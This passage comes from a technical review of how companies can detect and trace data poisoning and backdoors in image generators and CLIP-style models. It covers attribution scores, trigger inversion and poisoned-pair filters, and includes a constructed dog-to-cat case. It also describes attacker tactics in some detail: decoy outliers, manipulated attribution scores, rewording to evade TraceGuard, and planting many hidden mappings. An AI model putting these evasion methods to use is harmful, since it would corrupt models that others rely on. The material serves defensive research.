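The leverage $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much sample $i$ influences the model's prediction for that same sample. A sample whose prediction depends almost entirely on the sample itself has a leverage near 1 and gets a large correction.

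We can measure the error by turning the three-sample example into a regression. The model's prediction for a sample is the inner product of the sample's gradient with the two parameters. The target is 0 for both clean samples and 2 for $p$, and training minimizes the squared error. Without $p$, both parameters are zero. With $p$, the first parameter, which is also the model's output for the query, rises to 0.833, so the true effect of removing $p$ is a drop of 0.833.

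The influence function multiplies the score of 0.417 by the residual, the gap between $p$'s target and the model's prediction. The prediction is 1.667, so the residual is 0.333 and the estimate is 0.139, a sixth of the true effect of 0.833. The leverage of $p$ also happens to be 0.833, which gives a correction factor of 6, and multiplying the estimate by this factor recovers the true effect exactly.

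With ten copies of $p$, the correction hardly helps:

| Change in the model's output for the query | One poisoned sample | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removing all of them | 0.833 | 0.980 |
| Sum of influence functions | 0.139 | 0.019 |
| Sum of rescaled influence functions | 0.833 | 0.021 |

RIF still estimates each copy's effect correctly, but the sum of these effects is far smaller than the copies' joint effect, as with Murata and colleagues' ten identical samples. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum is accurate if different samples affect the model in nearly perpendicular directions, but copies all affect it in the same direction.

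The sign of the score matters here too. With ten copies and the residuals included, each copy has an influence of +0.002, while $b$ has −0.015 and $a$ has −0.004. A signed ranking still puts the poison first, whereas ranking by absolute value, as Thota and Nilizadeh do, would put all ten copies last.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested RIF on logistic regression with image, text and sound data. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training samples, retrained the model, and compared the real change with the predictions. RIF's predictions were close to the real change in almost every case, while those of influence functions were usually too low. On a set of cat and dog photographs, influence functions even ranked the removed groups in the wrong order, which would not have happened if every sample had needed a similar correction.

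Rubinstein and Hopkins tested poisoning on a classifier of cars and trucks. They added a test image to the training set with the wrong label and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. RIF came much closer to the real change than the influence function, which tended to underestimate it. They conclude that this kind of poison would fool a detector based on influence functions but that RIF would detect it. However, they measured how accurate the estimates were, not what share of poisoned samples a detector would find. They do not expect RIF to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

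A company could apply a similar correction to TRAK with little extra computation, because TRAK's kernel matrix is also a sum with one simple term per sample. Whether this would help on a diffusion model is unknown. It would mainly help against attacks that use a few unusual samples, but most of the attacks on image generators use dozens or hundreds of similar samples.

The better defense against those is to estimate the effect of a whole group at once. In the regression example, recomputing the curvature with all ten copies removed gives exactly 0.980. The company would first have to find candidate groups, for instance by clustering samples that have similar gradients or share an odd phrase in their captions. It could then estimate the joint effect of each group and retrain the model without the most suspicious one.

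### Tampering with the scores

Some attacks target the scores directly. Most come from research on paying people for training data, where a higher score means more money.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer who regularly buys data and pays for the samples with the highest attribution scores. A dishonest seller makes small changes to real samples before handing them over. The seller cannot see the other training data, the developer's model parameters or the attribution scores.

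In the Shadow Attack, the seller trains substitute models on similar data and adjusts the samples to raise their scores on those models. In the Outlier Attack, the seller only needs to query the developer's existing model. The seller changes the samples so that this model performs poorly on them. This makes them outliers, which many attribution methods score highly. In experiments on image classification and text generation, the Shadow Attack raised the seller's payment to between 200% and 456% of the original amount, and the Outlier Attack raised it to between 185% and 643%.

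*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes an attacker who controls the model's training but doesn't change the data. The attacker looks for parameters that give a chosen sample a high influence score while keeping the model's accuracy about the same. In tests on logistic regression with image features, the attack moved a randomly chosen sample to the top of the influence ranking 64% to 88% of the time while lowering accuracy by at most three percentage points. The best success rate was 94%, with a loss of 5.4 points. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some samples' scores cannot be manipulated, whatever model the attacker trains.

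This attack could matter to a company that relies on an outside firm both to train its model and to compute its attribution scores, because the firm could return a model that performs well but makes the wrong samples look influential. The company could protect itself by training a second model and checking whether the same samples rank high. The attack doesn't threaten a company that trains its own model and computes its own scores.

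Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, consider federated learning, in which several participants train one model without sharing their data. Each trains on its own data and sends the parameter changes to a server, which combines them and estimates each participant's contribution. The attacker mixes a few synthetic samples into its data, from classes it has few or no real examples of. It tunes these samples so that its parameter changes have an ordinary size and follow the direction the shared model is already moving.

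The attack consistently raised the attacker's attribution score without reducing the model's accuracy. In one example, the shares of most honest participants fell, while a few stayed the same or rose slightly. One participant can therefore change the others' shares, which would be a problem for a company that scores its data by supplier to decide whom to investigate.

Unlike these attackers, a poisoner wants low scores, and could in principle run the Shadow Attack in reverse, adjusting poisoned samples to lower their scores. This should be harder than raising them, because a seller can ignore what a sample teaches the model, while a poisoned sample must still push the model towards the bad output. Lowering its score for that output will tend to weaken that effect, unless the attacker exploits an error in the attribution method. None of the three papers tests the reversed attack.

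An attacker could add harmless outliers as decoys, whose high scores would fill the top of the ranking and push the real poison down. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, handwritten zeros ranked high for pictures of airplanes, which shows that outliers can get high scores in a diffusion model even when nobody intends it. The attacker might also make the decoys look like a particular artist's work, so that the company accuses the wrong person.

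Decoys that score high because they are outliers will often score high for unrelated queries too, while a mismatched pair should score high mainly for cats generated from prompts about dogs. The company can therefore discount samples that also rank near the top for pictures of bridges and teapots. Dividing each gradient by its length would also help, as it did with the zeros. Retraining without the flagged samples is the decisive check. If they were all decoys, the new model will still draw cats when prompted for dogs. This check makes false accusations less likely, but each round of decoys could require another full training run.

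### Triggers that nobody tries

Attribution needs a bad output to use as its query. The company in the dog case gets one quickly because many people ask for pictures of dogs. If the trigger is a rare phrase that only the attacker knows, the model may behave normally for months, and the company will have nothing to trace.

The company can search for a query that activates the poison. It could generate a few pictures for every common noun and use CLIP to check that they show the right thing. This would find swapped concepts but not a SilentBadDiffusion trigger, which combines several phrases, because there are too many combinations to try. The company could also try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, though some attacks are designed to defeat this. If it logs prompts and outputs, it may be able to recover a query once the attacker has used the trigger.

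Otherwise, the company needs a filter that works without a query, such as TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues built for models that link or describe images and text. It works in four steps:

1. CLIP turns every image and caption into a vector, and the filter finds the ten nearest neighbours of each.
2. The filter takes six measurements of each sample. Four compare its neighbours by image with its neighbours by caption. The fifth records how often its most common phrase appears in the dataset, and the sixth checks whether deleting a phrase would make the caption fit similar images better.
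3. It combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place the sample in the top 10%. Samples with high counts become suspects.
4. It looks for phrases that are common among the suspects but rare elsewhere, or for a sharp drop in one measurement near the top of a ranking. It uses these to revise the list of suspects, then removes them.

For one attack, called MP-Nav, the revision in the last step raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the share of clean samples removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

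Li and colleagues then tested attackers who know exactly how TraceGuard works. These attackers reword the poisoned text in two, four or eight ways so that each phrase repeats less often, alter the images so that their neighbours match the text better, or do both. MP-Nav is the closest of the three attacks to the dog case, because it trains a model to confuse one concept with another. BadCLIP++ is a backdoor attack on models like CLIP. Text-Guided Backdoor attacks image-search models, using an ordinary word as its trigger. The results below are averages over three training runs.

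| Attack | Change by the attacker | Success without the filter | Recall | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-Nav | None | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Four wordings | 95.4% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Altered images | 3.9% | 75% | 0.8% |
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 87.3% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Altered images and four wordings | 8.1% | 1% | 10.2% |
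| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Eight wordings | 11.5% | 29.3% | 28.8% |

Rewording the text did not help hide the MP-Nav or BadCLIP++ poison. Altering the images as well hid nearly all of the BadCLIP++ poison, but it also stopped the attack from working. This supports Li and colleagues' argument that poison must leave some trace in the dataset to work.

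Text-Guided Backdoor is the exception, as using two wordings cut recall from 100% to 12.7%. The attack seems to have stayed about as strong. Its measured success rate rose from 26.5% to 33.9%, but the second figure has a standard deviation of 19 points, so the rise means little. The fall in recall is too large to dismiss as noise. An attack that relies on repeated text can evade TraceGuard by repeating it less, but MP-Nav also leaves a mismatch between the images and the text, which is harder to remove.

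An attacker may not need to adapt. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data each time but found none of the poison at any of the four rates they tested between zero and 5%. This is puzzling because the filter found every poisoned sample in the main test, where the removal figures imply a poison rate of only about 0.3%. Its performance may depend heavily on which clean samples are in the dataset. Whatever the reason, a company facing a Nightshade-style attack at a rate of 0.05% could not rely on the filter.

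TraceGuard also removes samples from datasets that contain no poison. It discarded 5% to 10% of the samples in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of those in a clean dataset that mixed several sources. A company that has seen no bad output therefore cannot treat TraceGuard's list of suspects as evidence of an attack. If a bad output turns up later, the company could compute attribution scores for the suspects first, then for the rest of the data if removing the suspects does not fix the model.

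SAGE, which looks for samples similar to confirmed poison, doesn't need a query either. Han and colleagues discuss how an attacker might evade it but have not tested any of these strategies. The attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to the confirmed poison or more similar to the confirmed clean images. This is difficult without access to SAGE's network, and even an attacker who has the network does not know which images the expert will check. Han and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who does know.

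Han and colleagues regard variety among the poisoned samples as the more fundamental threat. SAGE assumes that the confirmed samples resemble the rest of the poison, and an attacker can break this assumption by varying the samples enough, without knowing anything about the network or the expert's choices. They expect this variation to make each sample less effective. The size of that loss also matters for attribution, since varied samples could weaken scores based on cosine similarity too. Researchers could measure this loss by training models on increasingly varied poison and recording the attack's success and each filter's recall.

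The expert may also mistakenly confirm a poisoned image as clean, and SAGE will then treat similar poisoned images as more likely to be clean. Han and colleagues did not test how much damage this would do. An attacker can make such mistakes more likely by using poison that looks normal, as Nightshade does. The company could reduce the risk by retraining without a doubtful group of images before confirming any of them as clean.

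## Recovering the attack's concept mapping

A company that has seen no bad output yet, or only one, can try to work out the attacker's rule. In the dog case, the rule is that a prompt for a dog yields a cat. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, describe rules of this kind as a mapping:

$$(c_s,\,w)\rightarrow c_t$$

Here $c_s$ is the source concept, $w$ is a trigger word and $c_t$ is the target concept. The model draws the target only if the prompt contains both the source and the trigger. In one example, a prompt for a stop sign gives a stop sign, but adding the trigger gives something like a speed limit sign. The dog case has no separate trigger, so the mapping is "dog" to cat. It runs in one direction, since prompts for cats still give cats.

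A trigger is only one part of a mapping, so a defender who recovers it may still not know which ordinary concept, if any, the attacker replaced. Recovering a pixel perturbation, as LightShed does, shows how someone altered a training image but not which concept the alteration imitates.

Once the company knows the mapping, it can generate as many cats from dog prompts as it needs and use them as queries for attribution. Knowing the mapping also makes the base-rate problem much smaller. In the Nightshade experiments, a million training pictures included 500 poisoned ones and, on average, 2,260 clean ones related to the attacked concept. A filter that caught all the poison and flagged 1% of clean pictures would raise about 10,000 false alarms in the full dataset, for a precision near 5%. Applied only to pictures with captions about dogs, the same filter would raise about 23 false alarms, for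 a precision of 96%.

### Inverting a trigger from the model

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model alone. Researchers developed it mainly for attacks that hide a pattern in the starting noise. In one such attack, BadDiffusion, the attacker changes the noising process during training:

$$x_t^*=\delta+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_0^*-\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

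The attacker's chosen output is $x_0^*$ and the trigger pattern is $\delta$. At the last timestep, the mixture is noise centred on the trigger instead of zero. A network learning to reverse this process must remove a little of the trigger at every step, so its predicted noise contains a multiple of the trigger, $\lambda_t\delta$. A defender can therefore search for a pattern the network removes in this way.

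Elijah searches at the first denoising step only and assumes that $\lambda_t$ is 0.5. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, derive a value for every step:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is one minus the amount of noise added at step $t$. They criticize Elijah's 0.5 as a guess without justification. On their own noise schedule, however, the formula gives 0.50 at the first denoising step, so the guess was a good one. The value is still 0.48 halfway through and falls to 0.005 at the end. PureDiffusion's advantage probably comes from using the other steps.

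The formula does not contain the trigger, so every trigger should have the same values of $\lambda_t$. This lets the defender measure them. The defender makes a copy of the suspicious model, plants a known trigger $\hat\delta$ in it, and computes how much of that trigger appears in the predicted noise at each step:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t^*,t)\cdot\hat\delta}{\lVert\hat\delta\rVert_2^2}$$

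PureDiffusion then starts from an arbitrary pattern and improves it by gradient descent on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t^*(\delta,\epsilon),t)-\lambda_t\delta\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The method picks a random timestep for each update. To reach timestep $t$, it runs the network from the first denoising step down to $t$, and the gradient passes back through all of those runs.

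Truong and Le tested the method on small BadDiffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each trigger made the model generate the attacker's image.

| Trigger and target image | True trigger | Elijah's trigger | PureDiffusion's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (14 pixels), hat | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Stop sign (18 pixels), hat | 75% | 0% | 68.75% |
| Heart, hat | 87.5% | 56.25% | 68.75% |
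| Tree, hat | 100% | 56.25% | 87.5% |
| Tree, cat | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| House, cat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First warning sign, cat | 62.5% | 93.75% | 100% |

All these rates are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 images, though the larger gaps are still convincing. A trigger can work without looking like the attacker's. For the smaller stop sign, PureDiffusion's pattern worked far more often than Elijah's but was almost as far from the true trigger (38.8 against 39.7). This mismatch hardly matters for attribution, because any working trigger produces the bad output that the defender needs as a query.

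TERD instead looks for a pattern that makes the denoising results from two different noise samples agree, then refines the pattern using the images it produces. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, add a similar consistency loss to PureDiffusion and report near-perfect detection of backdoored models. In their tests, Elijah and TERD worked well only when the poison rate was high and the trigger was simple, such as a white square. Inversion can also fail against attacks designed differently. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Parasite*, report that Elijah and TERD detected none of their backdoors in image-to-image models, where the attacker had partial control of training.

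None of this helps much in the dog case. According to *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023), BadDiffusion and similar attacks require changes to the training objective and the sampling process as well as to the data. An attacker who can only publish captioned pictures cannot change the objective or the sampling process. Truong and Le also exclude attacks on text encoders from their study.

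Trigger words are harder to recover by inversion than trigger noise patterns. Gradient descent can gradually adjust a noise pattern, which is a grid of numbers, but it can't do the same with words because they are discrete. A noise trigger also has a recognizable effect, since it shifts the predicted noise by a known amount and makes different starting noises lead to one image. Ordinary words also change the image, so a search for a word that reliably produces cats would find "cat" instead of the trigger.

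To expose a mapping whose target is cats, the defender has to find a word that produces cats when it shouldn't, which requires knowing what the word should produce. If the attacker also uses a separate trigger word, the defender has to search for pairs of source concept and trigger. With 10,000 candidates for each, there are 100 million pairs.

### Looking for mismatched outputs

When the source word is itself the trigger, an audit of common nouns can reveal the mapping. For each noun, the company counts how often CLIP gives each label to the pictures. If a noun has been attacked the way "dog" was, its pictures will repeatedly get the same wrong label. Some nouns will show this pattern without an attack, so someone has to look at the results. For example, "crane" may produce pictures of a machine when the company expected a bird.

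Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that an attack's concept mapping can also be visible inside the model. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 20,000 samples, including 200 poisoned samples that made the model associate "bird" with chandeliers. For the prompt "a photo of bird", the model drew a chandelier, and the cross-attention map for the word "bird" outlined it. When they poisoned "fish" instead, the map for "bird" still outlined a bird. In longer prompts, these maps could help identify which word produced the wrong object. If a cat appears in a picture of "a dog beside a piano", the map for "dog" should highlight the cat.

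Generated images can contain more of an attacker's pattern than the training data does. Pan and colleagues added a small patch to pictures that did not show garbage trucks and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". They trained Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a set of ten classes, with a poison rate of 10%, and then generated 1,000 images from the garbage truck prompt:

| | With the patch | Without the patch |
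|---|---|---|
| Picture does not match the prompt | 54.0% | 0.5% |
| Picture matches the prompt | 19.4% | 26.1% |

In total, 73.4% of the images had the patch. Pan and colleagues call this "trigger amplification". The effect is smaller than a rise from 10% to 73.4%, because the poisoned pictures all had the same caption. With ten classes of similar size, they would make up about half of the training pictures with that caption, so the amplification is from roughly half to nearly three quarters.

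At a poison rate of 1%, most of the images with the patch showed real garbage trucks, although no clean truck in the training set had one. A check that only compares objects with prompts would miss those images, so the company should also look for details that recur in the images for one prompt. Pan and colleagues found that increasing the guidance weight, a setting that makes the model follow the prompt more closely, strengthened the amplification, especially at higher poison rates, so the company could increase it during an audit.

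Three existing detectors of poisoned images worked better on the generated images than on the training set in every test, with an AUC 0.001 to 0.252 higher. Flagging a generated image doesn't identify the poisoned training files, but the image can serve as the query for attribution.

An audit of outputs becomes unreliable when an attacker poisons many concepts at once. Ding and colleagues poisoned between 100 and 500 common nouns, with 40 samples each, in a fine-tuning set of 50,000. As the number of poisoned nouns grew, the model began to draw incoherent pictures even for unrelated words such as "seashell" and "balloon". The cross-attention maps turned into scattered noise, and with 500 concepts poisoned they no longer showed a recognizable object for either "apple", which the attack had mapped to "hat", or "turtle", which it had not poisoned. Ding and colleagues call this "model implosion".

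Their explanation treats training as matching a network of text meanings to a network of visual features, with the training pairs as fixed points. They prove that, by their measure, this matching gets harder as more concepts are poisoned, and conjecture that past some level a practical model can learn only a distorted compromise. The scale of the attack matters here, since 500 concepts with 40 samples each would make up 40% of the fine-tuning data. They recommend going back to a version of the model saved before the attack. That restores the model but leaves the attack's concept mappings unknown, so the company would have to look for them in the data.

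### Looking for the mapping in the data

In a mismatched pair, the caption names the source concept and the picture shows the target concept. A filter that finds enough of these pairs can therefore reveal the mapping before the company has trained anything.

*What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun et al., 2025) introduces ConceptLens, a tool that checks each image and caption with a separate vision-language model. It measures how similar the image and caption are, how confidently the model predicts a hidden word of the caption from the image and the remaining words, and which parts of the image the model connects with each word. ConceptLens learns the normal range of these measurements from clean pairs and flags pairs that fall too far outside it. The hidden-word test could also suggest the attack's target concept. If the caption says "a photo of a dog" and the model gives "cat" a much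 higher probability than "dog" for the last word, the attack may be mapping "dog" to cat.

Chang and colleagues tested ConceptLens on attacks that confuse dogs and cats in Stable Diffusion, using 500 dog-related pairs. They compared it with CLIP similarity, a search for unusual training losses, and a check, in Stable Diffusion's own feature space, of each training picture against one generated from its caption.

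| Filter | Nightshade samples found | Swapped captions found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 89.4% | 77.2% | 19% |
| Generator's feature space | 100% | 26% | 16% |
| Training loss | 16% | 18% | 11% |
| ConceptLens | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |

The result for ConceptLens is hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of faulty samples mistaken for originals. That rate would have to be zero if the tool found every faulty sample, so they probably mean the usual rate. To poison the model, they replaced the original captions with "a photo of a dog". If only the poisoned pairs got this caption, ConceptLens could have detected the caption instead of the attack. Its perfect score on Nightshade is surprising because the altered pictures still look like dogs, and Shan and colleagues found that alignment filters missed about half of them.

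The result in the generator's feature space is easier to explain. Nightshade moves a picture's features towards those of a cat, so comparing features in that space should expose it. Ordinary photographs of a cat and a dog may not be far apart there, because the space mainly preserves what the generator needs to rebuild an image. This would explain why the check found only a quarter of the swapped captions. A company could use the generator's features to detect Nightshade and CLIP to detect swapped captions.

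A false-positive rate of 16% is far too high for filtering a whole dataset, but it is tolerable once the company suspects that the attack targets "dog". The filter would raise about 360 false alarms among the 2,260 clean pictures related to one concept. If it also found all 500 Nightshade samples, its precision would be 58%.

The pairs found by such a filter should also share something. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, use this in CASCADE, a detector they published in August 2026 for datasets that train CLIP. It works in two stages:

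1. A captioning model converts each image into a text vector. CASCADE measures how much better this vector fits the image than the real caption does. It sets aside pairs with a small gap as clean and takes the 100 pairs with the largest gap as its reference set of likely poison.
2. For every remaining pair, CASCADE measures how far the caption is from the reference captions on average. It then checks how unusual that distance would be for poison.

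The second stage uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new score with a set of reference scores. If $\alpha_i$ is the distance of reference caption $i$ from the other reference captions and $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ is the distance of the new caption, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha_{\text{new}}\}}{q+1}$$

where $q$ is the number of reference pairs and $\#$ counts those that satisfy the condition. With 100 reference pairs, a caption farther away than all of them gets $p=1/101$, or about 0.01. If 60 of them are at least as far away, $p$ is $61/101$, or 0.60. CASCADE clears a pair when $p$ is at or below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.05, it should wrongly clear at most 5% of the poisoned pairs.

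This guarantee covers missed poisoned samples but not false alarms, and it assumes the reference pairs are typical of the poisoned samples. They may not be, because CASCADE chooses the pairs with the largest gap between image and caption.

When Chen and colleagues set CASCADE to catch all the poison in a large set of captioned web images with a poison rate of 0.5%, it flagged an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs, compared with 45.84% for CLIP similarity. CASCADE flagged up to 11.38% of the clean pairs when attackers knew the method, varied their captions and made the poisoned images fit the captions better. At 5.79%, only about 8% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned, so the flags are useful for cleaning a dataset but not for identifying which pairs are poisoned.

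The nine attacks in the test added a visual trigger to images and gave them captions about one concept, usually bananas. Nobody trained a diffusion model in this experiment, but the grouping should still work on mismatched pairs. In the dog case, many of the 100 reference pairs would have captions about dogs and pictures of cats, and a person could identify the mapping in minutes. Nightshade would probably defeat the first stage, since a captioning model describes Nightshade's altered pictures correctly. The company could try replacing that stage with the check in the generator's feature space.

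### Concept-TRAK

Once the company suspects a mapping, it wants to know which samples made the model associate "dog" with cats. Ordinary attribution covers the whole image, so it would also return samples that contributed the snow. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) adapts influence functions to attribute a single concept.

Their query starts with two prompts, $c$ and $c_-$, which differ only in the concept of interest. For Pikachu, a cartoon character, the prompts might be "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The difference between the model's noise predictions for the two prompts shows what the concept adds to the picture:

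$$g=\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c_-)$$

Concept-TRAK then defines a loss that would push the prediction further in this direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)+\lambda g]-\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the program treats the bracketed expression as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient is then $-2\lambda J^{\top}g$, where $J$ lists how the predicted noise changes with each parameter. A step against this gradient strengthens the concept.

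For each training sample, a similar loss pushes the model's estimate of the finished picture towards that training picture. The score is the inner product of the two gradients, with an approximate inverse Hessian between them. A sample scores high if training the model to generate it would also strengthen the concept. Concept-TRAK replaces random noise with noise calculated from the picture and scales the gradient at each timestep to length one.

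A "global" query covers a concept in all the pictures the model generates for it, while a "local" query covers the concept in one picture. A local query for a generated bulldog returned training pictures of similar dogs.

Park and colleagues trained a small model on red and blue triangles and circles, leaving out red triangles, and then had it generate red triangles. When Concept-TRAK scored the training images for shape, 80% of the ten highest-scoring images were triangles. When it scored them for colour, 90% were red. DAS and D-TRAK found triangles every time but never a red image, because they give one ranking for the whole picture.

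In a harder test, Stable Diffusion was given a few example pictures of a new concept, which were hidden among 100,000 other images. On a sample of 48 cases, Concept-TRAK found 95.5% of the examples in its top ten, compared with 4% for TRAK. Adding the components one at a time raised the result from 4% to 26% with the concept query, 34% with the new training loss, 56% with the calculated noise, and 95.5% with gradient scaling. The largest gain came from gradient scaling, which has nothing to do with concepts and can be used in other attribution methods too.

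This test also doesn't show that Concept-TRAK measures influence on the model, only that it can find pictures of a concept. The examples trained only the vector for one special word, and the model's other parameters stayed fixed. Counting every picture of the concept as correct would be a mistake in a poisoning case, because clean cat pictures would be counted as poisoned.

### A constructed case: from "dog" to cat

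The following hypothetical case shows how a company could combine these methods. The dataset has the same proportions as in the Nightshade experiments (500 poisoned pictures and 2,260 clean ones related to dogs, in a million), but the audit and detection results are invented.

The company starts by generating 20 pictures for each of 5,000 common nouns. For "dog", CLIP labels 15 of them "cat" and one "fox". Even at the 8% error rate that Shan and colleagues saw in their clean models, the company would expect only one or two wrong labels, and it wouldn't expect so many errors to share the same label. Another 200 pictures give a similar result. Prompts for "puppy" also produce cats, while prompts for "cat" work normally. The company therefore suspects that the attack maps "dog" to cat.

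For the concept query, the company takes several of the generated cats and compares the noise predicted with the prompts "a dog running in snow" and "an animal running in snow". The difference is what the word "dog" now adds, including the features of a cat. A global query for "cat" would be a mistake because it would return clean cat pictures. The company also repeats the query on the same pictures with "cat" in place of "dog" and subtracts the new scores from the original ones, which should push the clean cats down the ranking. This assumes that the program computes each training gradient with the sample's own caption.

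Next, the company ranks the samples, for which it needs scores only for the 2,760 pairs whose captions concern dogs. At the rate reported for DMin, computing their gradients would take about 98 GPU-hours, compared with 35,500 for the whole dataset. Suppose the 600 highest-scoring pairs include 430 of the 500 poisoned ones. Precision would be 72% and recall 86%. This is better than most of the detectors in earlier sections achieved, because poison makes up 18% of the candidates instead of 0.05%.

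The company removes the 600 pairs, retrains and repeats the dog prompts. Seventy poisoned pairs remain, alongside 2,090 clean ones. If the poisoned pairs are mismatched pairs, the attack will probably be much weaker, since Shan and colleagues needed 500 to reach 77% success. If they are Nightshade samples, the new model will probably still draw cats, because the remaining poison equals 3.3% of the clean dog-related data and about 2% was enough for a 90% success rate. The company would then have to repeat the query with the new model's cats, score the remaining pairs and retrain again.

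Retraining is by far the most expensive step. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the company can repeat only that stage from the earlier model. Otherwise, it could first test the removal on a smaller model. In either case, it should also retrain after removing 600 dog-related pairs at random, because a change that would follow any removal is not evidence that the ranking works. A random choice would remove about 109 poisoned pairs and leave 391.

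The retest should cover more than the word "dog". If "puppy" still gives cats, some of the poison remains. If "dog" now gives poor pictures of dogs, the company has removed too much clean data.

Once the mapping is known, there are simpler alternatives to attribution. A person could check all 2,760 pairs in under eight hours at ten seconds each, which would be enough to find mismatched pairs. For Nightshade, the check in the generator's feature space needs no gradients. The company could also replace every dog-related pair with verified pictures. This would be easy for dogs but perhaps impossible for a little-known artist's style, and it would not identify the files that caused the problem. An experiment on Concept-TRAK as a poison detector should therefore compare it with these simpler methods, using the same mapping for all of them.

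### Related concepts and many mappings

With Nightshade, several neighbouring words will fail together, so the company may not know which one the attacker chose. The chosen word should fail most often. In the SDXL experiment, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the chosen word and 76% on its nearest neighbours. With 20 pictures per word, chance could easily hide that difference. The company would need about 300 pictures per word to detect it reliably.

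The company may not need to know exactly which words the attacker targeted. If the cats generated from "dog" and "puppy" prompts trace back to mostly the same training files, the company can treat the two words as one attack. The search should then include captions with any of the affected words, even though this adds clean pictures and lowers precision. A search limited to captions that say "dog" would miss a poisoned picture captioned "a beagle on a beach".

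Several attackers might also choose the same source. If one maps "dog" to cat and another maps it to car, a single average over all the bad outputs would mix two sets of training samples. The company should group the outputs by what they show and run a separate query for each group.

Planting many concept mappings in a model doesn't always cause implosion. Wang and colleagues used a method called Hydra to plant 500 mappings in Stable Diffusion, and about 95% of triggered prompts produced the attacker's target. By their CLIP-based measure, the poisoned model drew 93% of ordinary prompts correctly, compared with 96% for a clean model. In the same test, a model with 500 mappings planted by Nightshade drew 57% of ordinary prompts correctly.

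Hydra's attackers control the fine-tuning and use rare words as triggers. This version of the attack threatens companies that start from a downloaded model, but not those that train their own from scratch. An audit of ordinary nouns would find nothing, because each source concept works normally until someone adds its trigger. The company's own training data would not contain the poison.

### Attacks with no false mapping

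SilentBadDiffusion doesn't teach the model anything false about any single concept, so the prompt "red eyes" still produces red eyes. Checking what the model learned for each noun would therefore not reveal the attack, and neither would searching for images that don't match their captions. If the company later gets the infringing picture and its prompt, it could use Concept-TRAK to score the training images separately for each phrase in the prompt, though clean pictures with red eyes may score high too.

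Silent Branding is even harder, because no word in the captions refers to the logo. Chang and colleagues' tool, ConceptLens, has the same weakness in a related case. They poisoned a model to generate Pepsi when prompted for "cola", and ConceptLens could not find the poisoned samples because a picture of Pepsi does show cola.

A logo in the output is also weak evidence of an attack. Chang and colleagues inspected 79,200 pictures of everyday objects made with nine widely used generators and found many brand logos, with one brand usually dominating each kind of object. They attribute this to biased web data. To see whether a logo had become unusually common, the company would have to compare its model with an earlier version or with a model trained on different data.

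It also cannot rely on trigger amplification. When Jang and colleagues put a logo into half of the training pictures, it appeared in only about a quarter of the outputs. Their logo was spread over every kind of picture, unlike the patch in the garbage truck experiment, which was tied to one caption.

Concept-TRAK's main version needs a prompt or class for the concept, and the logo has neither. The company could create one by training a new word on cropped pictures of the logo, much as Park and colleagues did for the new concepts in their test. It could then use that word in a local query on a generated picture containing the logo. The training pictures with the logo should score high, but so would harmless photographs of the real product. To tell them apart, the company could look for signs of editing or check whether the suspicious pictures came from the same source.
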